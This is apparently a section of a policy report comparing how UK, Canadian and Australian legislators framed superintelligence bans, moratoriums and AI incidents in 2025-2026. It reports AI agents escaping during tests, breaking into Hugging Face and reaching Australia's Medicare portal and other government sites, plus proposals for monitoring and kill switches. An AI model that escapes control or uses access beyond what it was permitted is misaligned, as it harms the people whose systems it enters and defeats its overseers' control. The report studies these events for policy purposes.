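In November 2023 the Conservative government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced AI models. Labour took office in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had published neither a bill nor a consultation on this regulation.

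In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* argued that Labour should keep its promise by "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". That went well beyond the promise to regulate powerful models, which a government can do without forbidding any of them. But the argument let Labour members support a ban as a way of holding their party to its word.

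MPs discussed AI safety on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they do not vote. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured the debate. He divided his speech into the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world", and complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company. He wanted an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on the subject.

Most of the MPs who followed him used the product-harm frame, talking about chatbots that give dangerous advice, faked sexual images, scams, and novels that companies had copied to train AI (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ayoub Khan, another independent, said that few things posed greater risks than AGI but then talked about bots that spread misinformation. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI version of himself that became less useful as he made it safer. He had shut it down because refining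 it would have taken his staff away from casework.

Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, called for a ban on superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and under democratic control. He said the ban had to be global to work, with the United States and China taking part, and that Britain could use its "unique convening power" to bring them together. He did not explain how anyone would check that countries were complying. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would follow international rules on AI.

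### Four occasions in four weeks

Peers then raised superintelligence four times in less than a month. Fairfax began on 8 January by asking about the warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. Fairfax asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

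This was a large change from 2023, when he had wanted audits. He now thought that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 and that governments might have only five years to act. Baroness Cass, who belongs to no party, feared they had less. That might be too little time to develop audits that could distinguish a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, which is a reason to prefer a ban.

Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, wanted a ban on superintelligence "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". He was more specific than most speakers about how to enforce one. The most advanced AI depends on chips that companies make with a small number of very complex machines and install in huge data centres. He asked who should have access to those chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown systems like those in nuclear power plants.

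Two peers were more worried about other dangers. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, feared that Britain was becoming dependent on American technology that it could neither inspect nor abandon. If AI evaded control, she said, it would be because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible". Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, thought there was "a great deal of hype" about AGI and talked about power cuts and damaged undersea cables.

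Lord Hunt asked on 26 January how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. According to Hansard, he quoted the government's AI Security Institute, which had warned that in the worst case people could suffer a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. Three days later, he asked for an international moratorium on developing superintelligence.

Hunt argued that each company felt it had to speed up because its competitors were speeding up. If so, a company that stopped alone would only fall behind, so they all need a common rule. He noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind in London, had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). This offer carried little risk for Hassabis, because he would not have to act until everyone else had agreed.

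Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, described a moratorium with binding international rules as "our only hope". He cited estimates that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 to 20 percent, and said that even 1 percent would be unthinkable in aviation. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but thought it impossible while Donald Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted companies to tell the government what research they were doing.

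On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. The minister, Lord Leong, answered that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within "the next couple of years", which turned a possibility raised by some experts into a government forecast. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said without naming a source that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He also asked how small British AI companies could win more government contracts.

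### Missiles, embryos and Aquinas

Supporters of a moratorium had to show that countries could agree to give up a powerful technology. Hunt mentioned a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, probably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. That treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. He also mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 percent of countries have ratified.

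These treaties are good evidence that enemies can reach agreements, but weaker evidence that an agreement on superintelligence would keep people safe. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The convention was still worth having because most countries obeyed it. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, a treaty that most countries obeyed might not be enough.

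Lord Markham, a Conservative, criticised the nuclear comparison. He said North Korea had managed to build a bomb even though that takes enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can observe, and he thought superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret. Goldsmith's point about chips partly answers him, because training the most advanced models takes data centres that are also hard to hide. But Markham would be right if researchers found a way to train such models with far fewer chips.

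Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords AI committee, preferred as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol did not reach every country until 2009, although he told peers that every country had signed it within two years. It is still an encouraging precedent, but industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a country that wants superiority over its rivals has no substitute for superintelligence.

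Baroness Harding, a Conservative, argued on 8 January and again on 26 January that a country should decide what it wants from a technology before that technology becomes possible. Her example was the government inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that the philosopher Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Harding believed that the AI Security Institute was asking what models do, but that nobody was asking what they should do.

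Hunt used Warnock's inquiry into embryo research to support a moratorium, while Lord Tarassenko supported a similar inquiry instead of a moratorium. The history fits Tarassenko's use better, because Warnock's committee allowed research on embryos up to 14 days and British scientists prospered under that limit. A similar limit for AI would be harder to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence. A superintelligence built abroad could also endanger people in Britain, whereas an embryologist who broke the 14-day rule abroad did not.

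The Bishop of Hereford drew on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who defined love as willing the good of another. The bishop argued that peers make decisions with wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that actions "flowing from intelligence alone can be very bad ones indeed". He wanted a moratorium until people could build wisdom and love into machines, along with safe ways to shut the machines down. Many safety researchers similarly argue that a system can become more capable without acquiring better goals.

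### The dissenters

Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium. Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI and on giving the institute legal power to test models, which it could do only with companies' consent. Lord Patel, who also belongs to no party, said moratoriums would not work and scientists needed AI to learn how proteins cause or prevent disease. Clement-Jones and Goldsmith would probably have agreed that scientists needed AI for this research, because a ban on superintelligence need not cover a system that only studies proteins.

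Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the government had "no plan to suppress" superintelligence, because the desire to discover things is "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". He was more concerned about who would regulate it, and doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could do this when it was already struggling with online safety.

Markham came closest to the American framing of superintelligence as a race. He expected it to be "winner-takes-all" and feared that a "one-sided moratorium" would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but Markham's objection still applies if some countries refuse to join, or join and cheat. Markham proposed heavy spending on ways to switch AI systems off, which Britain could then offer to everyone.

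### Where was China?

British members seldom described China as Britain's opponent in a race. Markham worried about North Korea and did not mention China, which would be unlikely in a similar debate in Congress. Fairfax emphasised in 2023 that "prominent Chinese" academics had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Lake wanted China to join a global ban. Hunt said that no country, including China and "President Trump's US", would benefit from losing control of its military systems. Clement-Jones included China's rules for chatbots in a list of regulations that were ahead of Britain's.

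Some members treated China as a threat. Mohamed and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, both argued for regulation by citing a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's Claude to break into organisations' computers. In July 2023 the crossbench peer Lord Rees, an astronomer, said that AI could give China a planned economy "of the kind that Mao could have only dreamed of", according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

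Camrose, by then in opposition, quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. He took it as evidence that some countries and companies had stronger reasons to be fast than to be safe, and therefore as a reason for international standards. Lamar Smith had used the same remark in Congress in 2018 to argue that America must stay ahead.

Britain's position in AI helps to explain the difference. Several peers said that it ranked third in the world for AI investment, but the United States and China were far ahead. Members of Congress who want to slow AI development have to answer the charge that they are giving away a lead, but Britain has no lead to lose. Many British members thought diplomacy was the country's best chance of influence. Mohamed told MPs that if the United States and China raced to build the strongest systems, Britain should be the country that kept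 the technology safe.

A British ban could achieve only a limited amount because the countries and companies most likely to build superintelligence are mainly outside Britain. Neville-Jones expected the United States, rather than China, to block an agreement.

### What ministers replied

Ministers answered all these questions in much the same way. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told an MP that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that their possibility "must be taken seriously". Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd gave a peer the same wording (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January she told Hunt that people disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it.

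That is true, and it makes a law harder to write. But it is a poor reason to wait, because the government also accepted that the technology might arrive by 2030.

Ministers next pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models and was distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. Leong said it tested for "clear red lines", including whether a system could deceive people or copy itself. But the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model that crossed one.

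They argued mainly that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Under this approach, the medicines regulator checks AI that diagnoses patients, Ofcom deals with harmful online content, and equality law applies to software that decides who gets a job. The same program can pose very different risks in a hospital and a bank, so it makes sense to rely on regulators who know those fields.

The approach works much less well if the danger comes from the system itself. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether it gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI. Leong replied that AI has several layers, including data, infrastructure and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. Three weeks later, Clement-Jones told Lloyd that nobody could regulate the use of "something more intelligent than the regulator". The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July escaped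 during a test, before anyone had used them for something a sector's regulator could inspect.

Lloyd ended her reply to the moratorium debate by saying that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and by listing a £500 million fund for British AI companies and new zones for data centres. She did not say whether the government would support a moratorium if other countries did.

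### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. ControlAI had written Sobel's bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

His speech warned that superintelligence threatened both human control and national sovereignty. He said it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. He also told MPs that "we need to take back control", echoing, intentionally or not, the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. The appeal to sovereignty could attract members who have little interest in forecasts of extinction.

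The bill's definition fits that description. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quote almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced, though other clauses may have changed since the draft.

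The definition does not mention intelligence or compare the system with people. It also does not require that anyone has lost control of the system, so an AI that obeyed a hostile government perfectly would qualify if it could defeat the British authorities. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with a narrower test. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that amendment covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability.

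Because a superintelligence that meets the definition may already be too dangerous to stop, the draft also covers its "precursors", the things that would help someone build one:

- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, where known, for what. They would have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing weapons without meaningful human direction. They might, for example, have to filter their training data.
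- **Automated AI research.** It would be a crime to work on AI systems that carry out much of AI research themselves, if people do not approve the aims and methods before each important stage.

Someone who broke the ban could go to prison for life, compared with 20 years under the American bill. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would also order the destruction of the models involved. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

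The draft's rules on dangerous skills could reach well beyond superintelligence. A court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence wherever someone's work had materially improved one of those skills, and a model that gets better at writing software may also get better at hacking. The court would still have to decide whether the person had been reckless, but a company could easily risk prosecution over its next ordinary model. The ban would also bind the state, so the armed forces could not build such systems for Britain's defence.

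The bill would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting with other countries at least every six months. The British ban, however, would start three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did, and would apply only to work done in Britain or directed from there. Google DeepMind could so try to avoid it by moving its most advanced research, and the people in charge of it, abroad.

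### Damage or computing power?

Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train. The British draft treats computing power as something to monitor but doesn't use it to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

| System | Threshold of 10^25 operations | Sobel's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A weather model trained with 10^26 operations that can only forecast | covered | not covered |
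| A hacking system trained with 10^24 operations that could disable the police and armed forces | not covered | covered |
| An adviser trained with 10^26 operations that knows more than any expert but could not get round the authorities | covered | not covered |

Sobel's definition gives the more sensible answer for the first two systems because it depends on the danger rather than the size of the training run. The third system is harder to judge, because many people would call it superintelligent and its makers might discover only later that it could get round the authorities.

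A computing threshold is still much easier to obey. Under Sobel's definition, a company would have to judge whether a system that does not yet exist could defeat the British state. The answer would also depend on the state's defences, so an unchanged model might count as superintelligent one year but not the next because the police and the army had improved their computer security. The rules on precursors are meant to give companies earlier and clearer warnings, but they bring back the problem of covering ordinary models.

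### The letter and the refusal

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Goldsmith and Foster signed, as did the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell.

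The signatories came from an unusually wide range of parties, but they were a small minority. Parliament has 650 MPs and more than 700 peers, so about one member in 20 signed. More members had supported a milder statement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that over 125 wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Sobel, who had joined them, wrote that they also supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A member could agree with both positions and still prefer licences or compulsory tests to a ban.

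The government had already refused to support the bill, but it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without the government's help, because ministers control most of Parliament's time. Members often introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

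### A committee with a different complaint

Sobel also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. On 14 September, six days after he introduced his bill, the committee published a report that described AI very differently, focusing on people's privacy and their ability to challenge decisions a machine had helped to make. "Fundamentally," Sobel said, the aim was for people to know "when AI is being used in the decisions that affect you", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

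The committee wanted an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, a single regulator with power to enforce them, and a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. In Entman's terms, it defined the problem as injustice to individuals and the cause as weak law. This is closer to the product-harm frame, and to what most MPs had discussed in Westminster Hall, than to Sobel's speech about a rogue power.

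The two proposals are compatible, and both challenge the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use. The committee complained that existing laws focus on the users of AI instead of its designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release. A regulator with the power to do so could also look for signs of superintelligence. But the committee would ban particular uses of AI, such as those that violate people's rights, while Sobel's bill would ban a kind of system regardless of its intended use.

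### November in the Commons

The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. MPs probably did not debate it that day, since the following week the *Cambrian News*, a Welsh newspaper, still described a debate planned for 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

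The November debate, which Ben Lake led and called the first, was the first only in the narrow sense of being a full debate on superintelligence in the main Commons chamber. Peers had been debating advanced AI since at least 2023, and Lake had spoken about superintelligence in Westminster Hall eleven months earlier. Sobel had addressed the Commons chamber in September, but a speech under the Ten Minute Rule is not a full debate. The November debate gave the subject more prominence because it took place in the main chamber, in time the House sets aside for subjects chosen by backbenchers, but it could not change the law.

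Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". The phrase describes a loss of control more plainly than "superintelligence" does, and avoids the question of whether a machine is cleverer than people. Davies's article cites AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Lake also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation on AI. This was the request the government was most likely to grant, because Burnham had already said Britain was "uniquely positioned" to bring other countries together.

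## How do other national legislatures describe advanced AI?

Canada and Australia, like Britain, rely heavily on AI that American companies build. Their legislators have had to ask what a smaller country can do about systems it does not control. Some Canadian members want an international ban on superintelligence, while others mainly want AI made and run in Canada. In Australia the question became urgent in September 2026, when the prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

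Both countries are American allies with parliaments on the British model, so they are a poor guide to how legislators talk in Japan or India. China differs more fundamentally because the Communist Party controls who sits in the National People's Congress and what its members may openly oppose. A delegate's call for AGI would mainly show what the party allows people to say.

### A ban reaches a Canadian committee

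On 1 December 2025 the ethics committee of Canada's lower house heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour had helped to found ControlAI, the group behind the British campaign for a ban, and Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, advised it. According to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), Leahy defined superintelligence as AI "more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks" that could also act beyond human control. This threshold is higher than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which a system could meet by matching people.

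Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat to security and human survival, to start negotiating an international ban, and to prevent anyone from developing it in the country. Lord Fairfax made almost the same three requests in the House of Lords five weeks later.

Members of several parties took the warning seriously. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, found the testimony "very disturbing". Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois called AI "a monster in the making" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He suggested that rapid growth in computing power left less time than people thought.

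Some of the committee's witnesses feared extinction, but Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, said earlier witnesses had disagreed widely and some had been very positive about AI. However, Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, lists several other witnesses on AI risk, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and says that ControlAI's work led to this series of hearings.

#### What if other countries carry on?

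Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it slowed down and other countries did not. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to reply. Before the chair cut him off, Alfour said that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence.

Michael Barrett, another Conservative, returned to the problem, imagining a treaty without Russia or China in which Canada's adversaries continued "in an AI arms race while we just watch". Barrett did not claim that either country was trying to build superintelligence, as some members of Congress had claimed about China. His point did not depend on that claim, because anyone designing a treaty has to plan for countries that might refuse to join.

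Alfour answered by describing two stages that resemble Mark Beall's two races. He said a country gains from better systems as long as people can still control them, but every country loses once someone builds superintelligence.

This is a good argument against racing to the end, but it leaves countries with a reason to race most of the way. Leahy also said that people would probably not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late. If both men were right, a country could not tell when the first stage was about to end. It would have to stop early and give up some of the benefits that Alfour agreed were real, which was what Hardy feared. They proposed an international agreement on the "precursors" of superintelligence, such as AI that does AI research, so that no country would give up those benefits alone. Leahy called this "tractable but hard".

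Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked whether the witnesses wanted to stop the development or the use of these systems. He said Canadians were already using persuasive AI, most of it built by companies outside Canada. Leahy wanted people to keep the AI they had and governments to control what companies developed next. Like Lord Markham in Britain, he admitted that AI was harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Sari hoped for an international agreement but was not optimistic.

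Thériault then described a fallback. A week earlier, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns about superintelligence, had told the committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible and proposed that countries build an "off-switch", meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions they would need to halt the most advanced AI together later. Leahy, who did not know the details, replied that governments could not wait until they saw a superintelligence. That is an objection to using the switch too late, and governments could agree in advance to use it at an earlier sign, such as AI taking over most AI research. They would then have to agree on how to recognise the sign.

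The government had other priorities. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, pointed out that its existing AI strategy listed commercialisation first, then standards, then talent and research. He also quoted Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, who had wanted to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Thériault complained that Solomon did not want to meet the committee, but the minister appeared on 5 February 2026, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026).

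### "Hegemons and hyperscalers"

Solomon took questions from the whole Senate, Canada's appointed upper house, on 14 April 2026. Nobody mentioned AGI or superintelligence in the session, published as the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senators asked about jobs, children, health records and Indigenous languages, but they and Solomon often returned to sovereignty. The concern was that Canada depends on foreign companies, which are subject to foreign laws, and the proposed remedy was for Canada to own more of its AI.

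Senator Deacon said that outside suppliers develop nearly 40 percent of the federal government's AI systems, and that only 19 percent of those suppliers are Canadian, while close to 70 percent are American. Solomon, quoting Prime Minister Mark Carney, said Canada did not want to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant countries and giant cloud-computing companies. He wanted the government to buy from Canadian AI companies such as Cohere. He also promised a public supercomputer and pointed to a $300 million fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing power.

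Senator Hay asked about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Solomon agreed that putting a data centre in Canada was not enough to protect data held in an American company's cloud. He promised a fully Canadian system for the most sensitive government data. For other data, he suggested encryption that would keep the contents secret even if the company had to hand the data over. He conceded that Canada might still lose access to the tools it needed to use that data.

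Senator Carignan's questions showed a dependence that would be much harder to end. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, but was sharing it with selected organisations so they could repair their own. Carignan asked whether Canada would be included. Solomon, who had met Anthropic's leaders that morning, could not say. Canada needed access to this particular American model to check its defences, and a Canadian data centre would not have provided it.

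The sovereignty argument therefore applies better to data, procurement and jobs than to superintelligence. If Alfour was right that no country could control a superintelligent system, one built in Canada would be as dangerous as one built in the United States.

According to the Senate of Canada, Leahy testified to its transport and communications committee the day after Solomon's appearance, this time as ControlAI's United States director. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) reported the following week that a Senate committee witness had called for a ban to protect democracy and prevent human extinction. Senators heard two very different accounts of AI within days.

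Senators also discussed AI in a long-running debate started by Senator Moodie. In the Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Marty Klyne compared AI's importance to that of nuclear energy and "the advent of language itself". Senator Prosper, who had asked Solomon in April about translating Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language, began a June speech in the same debate by discussing AI-designed biological weapons.

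### How much support does a Canadian ban have?

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" system that would prohibit superintelligence internationally. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They included Steven Guilbeault and Judy Sgro from the governing Liberals, several Conservatives and several senators.

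A June 2026 copy of the statement names 13 people, one of whom, Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The total probably passes 30 only because it includes the Bloc's other MPs. One signature for a whole party is strong evidence of the party's position but weaker evidence of each member's views.

The statement is also easier to support than a bill. It makes protection from superintelligence a priority "at home and abroad", but it calls only for a negotiation. A member who shared Hardy's fear of falling behind could support it, because a successful agreement would bind Canada's competitors too. Members can also support a ban while being concerned about sovereignty. Senator Mary Jane McCallum, who had asked Solomon about Indigenous peoples' control of their health data, signed the statement.

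ControlAI also prepared a German version of the statement. One copy listed a single supporter, the politician Matthias David Mieves, and still said that "Canada should negotiate" the ban. The mistake shows that the group reused text across countries, but a campaign page is not evidence of how the German parliament debates AI.

### A school shooting and a chatbot bill

The Canadian bill closest to becoming law in autumn 2026 was about chatbots. In February, a shooter had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. In September, Mother Jones reported that the shooter had discussed the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom with ChatGPT. Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

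The government's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have procedures for users who might hurt themselves or others. Robert Diab, a law professor, expected it to pass. The bill fits the product-harm frame, although dependence on American companies was also an issue. Solomon had told senators in April that OpenAI's safety system reported to the FBI, and that he had demanded direct contact between the company and Canadian police.

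C-34's duties cover what a chatbot might say to its users but don't address an agent that escapes during testing. When asked at a conference in Montreal that September whether AI threatened humanity's existence, Solomon replied only that "we take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, was more openly sceptical on the same panel. He said that figures such as a 10 percent chance of extinction were a "gut vibe check" and misled the public. He is right that nobody has measured this probability, but that does not make the danger small. Cohere also stands to gain from the government's policy of buying Canadian AI, and strict rules on advanced models could affect the company.

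Carney went further in an international statement than his minister did in Canada. On 22 September, he was one of 20 national leaders who signed a statement proposing that the United Nations' members explore a new international institution. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the institution could set standards, help countries check one another's compliance and convene them when AI crossed certain thresholds. It could do much of the verification that a ban would need, but the proposal does not commit anyone to a ban. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he mentioned its planned chatbot rules and its $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

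*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that by December, MPs from several parties were interested in creating a permanent committee on AI. The committee's remit would matter because the ethics committee had discussed extinction, while the Senate's session with the minister had mostly covered adoption, safety and sovereignty.

### The Medicare portal

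Australian legislators were already suspicious of American AI companies before OpenAI's agent reached Medicare. In 2024 a Senate committee wanted a new AI law to classify general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, as high-risk. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the committee accused developers of secrecy and of the "overt and explicit theft" of Australians' copyrighted work. The committee also worried about employers using AI to watch their workers. These complaints fit the product-harm frame, with large foreign companies as the main cause of harm.

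On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model that the company was evaluating got into the Medicare portal and read non-public statistics. OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers and had not seen personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while checking for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

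OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised on 6 October to a parliamentary committee of 12 MPs and senators in Sydney, which Sam Altman had declined to attend. The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

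Many of the questions were about the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted more facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to discuss with other technical people. The government was considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one.

A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. The government waited 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it found out. Even if the law had required a report on the day of discovery, Australia would have heard only 10 to 40 days sooner. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its model had done.

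Better monitoring is the remedy for that. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company now watched models in real time during training and had an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. He also said it had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and Australia would need a way to check that the monitoring worked.

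Kwon also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. This is a sensible defence against any hacker, but it shifts some of the cost to the victims. Leahy had told the Canadian committee that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, who he thought was usually the developer.

The same committee heard from musicians and publishers about copyright. Annabelle Herd, who represents record companies, warned that artists would be "the roadkill" if Australia relaxed its rules so that AI companies could train on their work. An agent taking government data and a company taking songs can both look like foreign developers using what belongs to Australians without asking. A separate Senate inquiry was examining data centres and their use of water and energy. Its chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, asked Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to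 appear in Canberra, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»*.

The agent read non-public statistics. Bernie Sanders later said it had hacked into Australia's health care system, which makes the breach sound more serious. In Sydney, the most prominent complaint was that a company had failed to tell a government what its product had done, and the remedy under discussion was modest as well.

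### Different kinds of dependence

Superintelligence comes up in the Canadian discussions but not in press accounts of the Australian hearings. Those accounts cover only a few exchanges from four days of hearings, so someone may have raised it there. Canadian and Australian members also differ in what they think their country depends on.

| Occasion | Superintelligence named? | Rival or dependence | Main remedy |
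|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian ethics committee, December 2025 | yes, by witnesses and members | Russia and China as possible rivals; AI built abroad | international agreement |
| Canadian Senate with Solomon, April 2026 | no | American suppliers and cloud companies | Canadian companies and computing power |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement, 2026 | yes | no particular rival | a verified international ban |
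| Australian committee, October 2026 | unclear | foreign developers' willingness to disclose breaches | compulsory incident reports |

Dependence can be used to justify conflicting policies, much as the race with China is in Congress. Canada wants more computing power at home so that it relies less on American companies. Alfour listed data centres among the precursors of superintelligence and wanted every one of them to have a kill switch. A new Canadian data centre could therefore make Canada less dependent on those companies while adding to the danger of superintelligence. The government can reconcile the two aims most easily before construction, when it can still make its funding conditional on a kill switch and outside inspection.

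## What led legislators to change their language?

Canadian MPs discussed a ban on superintelligence seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Press accounts of Australia's inquiry into a real intrusion do not mention superintelligence. This suggests that legislators were not simply reacting to what AI systems did. One likely reason for the difference between the two countries is that ControlAI had been briefing Canadian legislators one by one.

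Two countries are too few to establish what led legislators to change their language, and company executives, lobbyists, voters and committee assignments may all have contributed. ControlAI's briefings have the best-documented link to the calls for a ban in Britain and Canada. The break-ins of 2026 better explain why many more members of Congress began to worry about losing control of AI that summer.

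### What researchers have counted

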